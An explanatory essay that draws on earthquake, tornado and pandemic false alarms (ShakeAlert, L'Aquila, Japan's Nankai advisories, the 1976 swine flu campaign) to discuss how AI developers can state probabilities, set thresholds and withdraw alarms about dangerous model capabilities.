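On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, although no earthquake had occurred. People hundreds of miles away received phone alerts telling them to take cover, according to Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation of the false alert. ShakeAlert misread signals from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the data centres, one was broken, and one in a city picked up local noise. The software has safeguards against such signals, but they failed to stop the alert.

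ShakeAlert needs at least four sensors to agree before it declares an earthquake, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). This rule protects against false alerts only to the extent that sensors fail independently, and in the Nevada case a single fault caused three of the sensor failures. Suppose each separate failure has a one in 1,000 chance of happening at a given moment. Five independent failures would coincide once in a million billion moments. If three of the five share a cause, only three separate failures have to coincide, which would happen once in a billion moments, or a million times as often. Several AI tests that share a faulty scaffold or grader can likewise agree on a wrong answer.

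Staff on duty checked the data and removed the earthquake from the website, but the alert had already gone out. Nobody can approve each early warning, because the shaking would arrive first. The USGS could require matching readings from more sensors, but that would also delay warnings of real earthquakes. It says it is changing how the software recognises false signals while keeping the requirement for very fast alerts.

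### The tremors at L'Aquila

Forecasters have time to discuss their evidence, but they may still describe it badly. Hundreds of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, over about three months in early 2009. Residents grew more anxious when a laboratory technician issued unofficial predictions based on radon gas measurements. A tremor of about magnitude 4 struck on 30 March, and the government's commission on major risks met there the next day.

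Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. But small tremors release far too little energy to make a fault safe. It would take about 2,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4.1 to match the energy of one of magnitude 6.3. A cluster of tremors also makes a larger earthquake more likely.

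A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck in the early hours of 6 April and killed 309 people. Relatives later testified that some victims would normally have gone outdoors after a tremor, as local families had long done, but stayed inside because of the reassurance.

In 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused them of assessing the risk carelessly and falsely reassuring the public, not of failing to predict an earthquake, as news reports often said. An appeal court acquitted the six scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

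Nobody could have known that a large earthquake was coming. The commission could truthfully have said that one was more likely than usual but still improbable. The evidence didn't support the claim that there was "no danger". An AI developer makes the same error if it reports that a model has no dangerous capability when it knows only that its tests didn't find one.

Within months of the earthquake, the Italian government had asked an international commission of seismologists how to use short-term forecasts. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the commission's report, advised the authorities to give the public regular, authoritative information about short-term probabilities and to fix in advance the probabilities that trigger each level of alert. Those thresholds should be based on an analysis of costs and benefits, including less tangible benefits of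 information such as helping people to prepare psychologically.

When seismologists publish the probabilities routinely, people are less likely to treat a new statement as an alarm in itself. If people hear from them only during a crisis, they may take any announcement as a sign of disaster, which gives officials a reason to say nothing or to sound reassuring. Regular figures also give people something to compare a new one with. Without that, a rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 can sound terrifying because it is a hundredfold increase, or trivial because the chance is still only 0.1%. If officials fix thresholds in advance, they don't have to choose one while frightened residents and local businesses press them for opposite answers.

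### Whether to evacuate

A raised probability can still be very low. *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2009) puts the chance that a moderate earthquake will be followed by one at least as large at 2% to 5%. Most of those later earthquakes would be only slightly larger. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude, a 5% chance of another earthquake of magnitude 4.1 or more implies only about a 0.03% chance of magnitude 6.3 or more. This rough estimate is based on a single earthquake. Three months of tremors could justify a higher figure, but probably not a high one.

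After the disaster, the same researchers returned to the question in *Are short‐term evacuations warranted?* (van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi, 2010). They combined the probability of a large earthquake with its likely effects on L'Aquila's buildings and people, and weighed the result against the cost of evacuation. They found that the tremors had clearly raised the danger, but not enough to justify evacuating even the vulnerable buildings.

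A simplified calculation shows why evacuation fails a cost-benefit test. Suppose a large earthquake has a 0.03% chance of striking this week and would kill one resident in 250. Each resident's chance of dying is then about 1.2 in a million. If society is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death, it should spend at most $12 per resident on a week's evacuation, less than the price of one night in a hotel. For people in buildings ten times as dangerous, the limit is $120, which is still too little to cover a week away.

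This doesn't excuse the reassurance. L'Aquila's families could easily go outdoors for a few hours after a strong tremor, and the reassurance discouraged them from doing so. Officials who decide against an evacuation can still tell people that the danger has risen and suggest easy precautions.

### Japan's megaquake advisories

Japan has built a public warning system around such low probabilities. The Nankai Trough, a plate boundary off its southern coast, has repeatedly produced earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more. In 2024, the government put the chance of another within 30 years at 70% to 80%, or about 0.1% in an average week.

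On 8 August 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near the western end of the Nankai Trough. Experts met at once, and within three hours the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first megaquake advisory for the trough. The agency said the chance of a very large earthquake within a week had risen to about one in several hundred, several times the usual figure. It based this estimate on worldwide records, in which six of 1,437 earthquakes of at least magnitude 7 (0.4%) had been followed within a week by one of about magnitude 8 or more nearby.

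Japan uses a similar advisory for its northern Pacific coast, where a magnitude 7.3 earthquake preceded the magnitude 9.0 disaster of March 2011 by two days. The agency first issued this advisory on 9 December 2025, a few hours after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori. The advisory covered the coast from Hokkaido to Chiba, near Tokyo, and the agency put the chance of a much larger earthquake within a week at about 1%.

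The rules, which the government had set before either earthquake, link each trigger to a response:

| Announcement | Trigger | Chance of a very large earthquake within a week | What the government asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nankai advisory | Magnitude 7.0 to 7.9 in the monitored area | About 0.5% | Carry on with daily life, check supplies and be ready to flee |
| Northern advisory | Magnitude 7.0 or more in or near the danger zone | About 1% | The same |
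| Nankai warning (never yet issued) | Magnitude 8.0 or more on the plate boundary | About 7% | People who could not escape a tsunami in time leave for a week |

In August 2024, many people and institutions went further than the government had asked. The prime minister cancelled a trip to Central Asia, tourists cancelled hotel bookings, and shops ran short of bottled water. High-speed trains slowed down on part of the line between Tokyo and Osaka. Some towns closed their beaches at the height of the summer holidays, while others on the same coast kept theirs open, since the advisory left such decisions to them. In December 2025, the government again asked people to go to work and school as usual while keeping emergency bags close at hand.

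No very large earthquake followed either advisory, and both ended after a week. If the stated probabilities were right, there was about a 98.5% chance that neither advisory would be followed by such an earthquake, so this outcome is not evidence that the advisories were mistakes.

### Matching the measure to the probability

Under the cost-ratio rule, a measure is worthwhile at a weekly probability of 0.5% only if it costs less than 0.5% of the loss it would prevent.

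Suppose checking its supplies would cost a family $20 in time and money and save it $10,000 worth of hardship in a megaquake. The cost is 0.2% of the loss prevented, so the check is worthwhile if the probability of a megaquake is above 0.2%. If leaving home for a week would cost $1,500 and prevent an average loss of $40,000, the probability must be above 3.75% to justify leaving. Between these two thresholds, the family should check its supplies but stay home. At the 7% probability of a Nankai warning, it should leave.

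At the usual weekly probability, a measure that costs less than 0.1% of the loss it would prevent is already worthwhile, so people shouldn't wait for an advisory to take it. Bolting a bookcase to the wall is probably one such measure. The advisory changes the right decision only for measures that cost between 0.1% and 0.5% of the loss they would prevent, such as the family's check of its supplies. It can also remind people to take measures that were already worthwhile.

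People on the same coast may reasonably respond differently. Someone in a modern building on a hill has little to gain by leaving. A frail person whose home a tsunami could reach within minutes might have a one in ten chance of dying in a megaquake. Using the same value of $10 million per death, leaving for a week would be worth up to $5,000 to that person even if the chance of a megaquake that week were 0.5%. Japan asks people to evacuate only at the higher level, but a family with a frail relative near the beach could sensibly leave sooner.

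AI developers could publish a similar schedule. A developer that puts the probability of a dangerous capability at 1% could tighten access to the model's weights and prepare its safeguards, but pause training only at a much higher probability. This would give it options between announcing a crisis and announcing that all is well. Japan's experience in 2024 suggests that the developer should also say what it is *not* asking people to do, since some will otherwise take much more drastic measures than it asked for.

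### Alarms that nobody can score

Seismologists can learn from their mistakes quickly because they soon find out whether a warning was right. Between October 2019 and September 2023, ShakeAlert sent 41 public alerts for earthquakes of at least magnitude 4.5 and missed 12 others of that size that caused some shaking. Researchers can also test new software on old recordings, as they did with the earthquakes in Türkiye. Forecasts of rare events take longer to check. An event with a probability of 0.5% should follow only one in 200 advisories on average, and Japan may never issue that many, but the worldwide record of 1,437 earthquakes gives the figure some support.

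An alarm about an AI model's latent capability may never be shown false. If testers fail to find the ability, it may still be there, and they will probably turn to newer models before they have tried everything. Precautions can also hide a false alarm. If a developer restricts a model and nobody misuses it, the restrictions may have worked or the model may have been harmless anyway. Taking cover, by contrast, doesn't stop an earthquake, so people still find out whether they needed to. A developer that raises many false alarms about its models might therefore never discover that its threshold is too low.

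Seismologists can also use the number of small earthquakes to estimate roughly how often to expect large ones, because earthquakes become rarer by a steady factor with each step up in magnitude. AI researchers have no comparable law for calculating how often catastrophic misuse should occur from a count of minor incidents, so any probability they put into the cost-ratio rule depends much more on judgement.

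Acting on the first weak signal is usually easier to justify for earthquakes than for AI models. An earthquake early-warning system that waits another ten seconds may alert people after the shaking has reached them, while a developer can usually spend another week testing a model.

Developers could make some of their alarms easier to score by attaching a prediction to each. A developer might, for example, give a 30% chance that a well-equipped outside team will get the model to take over a particular test network within three months. After several dozen such predictions, anyone could check whether those given a 30% chance had come true about 30% of the time. This would test the developer's judgement about what its models can do, but not about how much harm they would cause.

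## What false alarms do to trust

A false alarm does further harm if it makes people slower to respond to the next alarm. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*.

The cost-ratio rule considers one decision at a time, so its threshold may be too low for a series of alarms. If *T* is the loss that a false alarm causes by weakening later responses, raising the alarm is worthwhile only when:

*p* > (*C* + *T*) / (*C* + *T* + *M*)

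Suppose a miss does 19 times as much harm as the direct harm of a false alarm, and people will face one real danger later. If a false alarm today removes 5% of the benefit of warning them about that later danger, the lost benefit (*T*) is 0.95 times the direct harm of the false alarm (*C*). The threshold for raising an alarm then rises from a 5% probability of danger to about 9%.

Trust matters most when an alarm requires other people to act. A developer can guard its own model's weights whether or not anyone believes its warnings, but it needs people to believe them if it wants rivals to pause or hospitals to fix their software.

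### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used this variation to study casualties from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher.

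In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked residents within a month of each storm how they had responded to the warnings, which casualty records don't show. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The estimate implies that ten extra percentage points of false alarms cut the odds of acting by about 18%. If 60% of people would otherwise have acted, that would lower the share to about 55%.

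Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the local share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had taken precautions. Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because at 95% confidence the surveys are consistent with a drop of at most about 6% in the odds of acting when the share of false alarms rises by ten percentage points.

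The studies' methods may explain more of the disagreement. Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of a past tornado, which are less reliable than answers given within a month of one. False alarms were also so common in their sample that the effect might have levelled off. On average, 87% to 88% of local warnings had been false, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. But counties with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter or Trainor and colleagues couldn't measure.

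It is also unclear how the effect would work, because people don't seem to keep count of false alarms. Participants in the southeastern surveys guessed that about 39% of warnings were false, and their guesses were unrelated to the local record. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly *more* likely to have taken precautions, perhaps because people who often take shelter notice more of the times they didn't need to.

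Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue a warning when in doubt. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, however, American forecasters now accept more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms. Simmons and Sutter's results don't clearly favour either policy, since they suggest that fewer false alarms would save roughly as many lives as would be lost through later or missing warnings.

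### Fewer alarms or better ones

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) reports that the analysis covered 354 students, who each played 60 nights, and that salting cost $1,000 while an unsalted frost cost $5,000. Salting was therefore worthwhile when the chance of frost was above 20%.

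Most participants got advice from a computer, which recommended salting above a threshold that differed between groups. Some also saw the probability of frost. There were 18 frosts in all:

| Threshold for advising salt | Times advised | False alarms | Frosts missed | Trust out of 6, advice only | Trust out of 6, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
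| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms but made no significant difference to people's trust, their decisions or how closely they followed the advice. At the 20% threshold, showing people the probability improved their decisions and made them follow the advice more closely. It also seemed to raise trust, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Even the most cautious computer was wrong in more than half of its recommendations, so the experiment can't show what would happen if false alarms became rare.

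Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a clearer cry-wolf effect. In each of 100 rounds, 240 students chose between paying a fixed price and risking a larger loss. When the price was high, most students normally took the risk. Students then followed 88% of warnings to pay when they saw the probability of a loss, 62% when they got only a recommendation, and 82% when they got both.

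Each earlier wrong forecast also lowered the odds that students would follow the next advice to depart from their usual choice, by about 5% when they saw a probability and 9% when they didn't. Bolton and Katok attribute the difference to the false certainty of a recommendation without a probability. In a follow-up with 118 students, explaining how the advice was worked out did little to make up for leaving out the probability.

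People who are given a probability can also do too little. In one of LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting the roads was worthwhile when the chance of frost was about 17% to 23%, but people who saw that probability salted less often than people who saw only a temperature forecast. Many AI dangers that justify precautions are no more likely than that. A developer should therefore say what it recommends as well as how likely the danger is.

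### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In early 1976, a new influenza virus spread among more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. Investigators looked for it in nearby communities and found no cases.

The government's vaccine advisers concluded in March that a pandemic was possible. Manufacturers grew influenza vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters needed to fertilise more. One adviser suggested making and storing the vaccine. President Gerald Ford instead announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population of more than 200 million.

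*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), written by two people who helped lead the campaign, reports that it vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn. The pandemic never came, but doctors found what looked like an unusually high number of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and occasionally death, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the campaign on 16 December and never resumed vaccination against swine flu.

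Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the decisions for the next health secretary. In *Reflections*, a chapter of their 1978 report, they estimate that the side effect killed about one in two million people vaccinated, which implies roughly 20 deaths. They think the government was entitled to start making vaccine at the first hint of a killer virus, and that its mistake was to commit at the same time to injecting everyone. Only making the vaccine was urgent, so the government could have waited for a second outbreak of a stated size before starting vaccination.

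Officials had also not said what evidence would make them change course. They told Ford there was a "strong possibility" of a pandemic but refused to give a probability. As long as a pandemic remained possible, he had no grounds for stopping. A developer that acts because it "cannot rule out" a danger, without saying what would rule it out, is in the same position.

Sencer and Millar reply that if the virus had started spreading, it would have outrun any vaccination campaign that began afterwards. They also argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated people within two months of another outbreak, but nobody tested that claim. The defence is therefore reasonable for the early decision in March, but much weaker for carrying on in October, when vaccination began after about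 eight months without another outbreak. The lack of stopping conditions was the worse error, and even Sencer and Millar accept that the decision to begin immunisation deserves serious question.

The government probably also lost some credibility because of the campaign. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the Centers for Disease Control, which Sencer directed, had been almost the last federal agency that journalists trusted. Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to accuse the agency of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new, though they didn't measure whether the public later ignored its advice. Years later, Fineberg told WNYC Studios that health officials tend to be blamed whether or not they act, but that their long-term credibility matters too.

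### GPT-2 and the marketing charge

An early example from AI is GPT-2, a language model that could write several fluent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. The company released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

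News reports called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", and critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. People who doubt newer warnings still cite the episode. Yet it is hard to say whether the alarm was false. GPT-2 could indeed write plausible text, but the feared harm didn't appear. OpenAI hadn't defined a capability threshold or tested how much the model would help a propagandist, so nobody could check its judgement. The precaution was also mild, delaying the full release by only about nine months.

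The charge that danger announcements are marketing is partly fair. A company that calls its model dangerous is also telling customers and investors that it is powerful, so its word alone is weak evidence. But a commercial motive doesn't make the warning false, and outsiders can check it by testing whether the model can do what the company claims.

This kind of check has been possible for recent warnings about hacking. Browser makers can reproduce an attack that a model has built, and AISI tested Astra on a network of its own. The charge is harder to answer for the precautionary ratings in biology, which lack such proof, and for OpenAI's first announcement about Astra, which included no test scores.

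### Keeping people's trust

A false alarm can still have been right to raise, because anyone who uses a low threshold will take some precautions that prove unnecessary. Making the swine flu vaccine was a justified precaution, while ShakeAlert's warning of a nonexistent earthquake in Nevada was a malfunction. People seem to care about the difference. When Trainor and colleagues asked them to define a false alarm, 35% described a warning given without good reason, and a somewhat larger group described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen.

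People can make that distinction only if they know why someone raised the alarm, so a developer has good reason to publish the grounds for an alarm, including test results and the assumptions behind them. Some details of an attack have to stay secret, but outside testers can check those details and publish their conclusions.

The experiments provide the best support for stating a probability, but they involved frosts and small sums of money, not catastrophes. An AI developer's estimate will also be much less reliable than a weather forecast. A rough range is still better than "we cannot rule it out", because people then know in advance that the alarm may turn out to be false.

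The case for stating what would cancel an alarm rests mainly on one persuasive example, the swine flu campaign. A developer could promise to lift an alarm if a second team, allowed to train the model, cannot get it to do a specified set of tasks by a given date. The developer should choose the tasks before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it may be tempted to keep an alarm that makes the model look impressive or drop one that delays a sale.

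There is less evidence about withdrawing alarms openly. The National Weather Service doesn't tell the public when a tornado warning has proved false, or why, which may partly explain why people's impressions are so far from the record. An open withdrawal would at least correct those impressions, but it may not restore trust. In another of LeClerc's experiments, participants who started with poor forecasts did not regain their trust when the forecasts improved. If a developer withdraws an alarm but keeps some safeguards because they are cheap or useful against other dangers, it should say so, or people will reasonably assume that it still believes the original warning.
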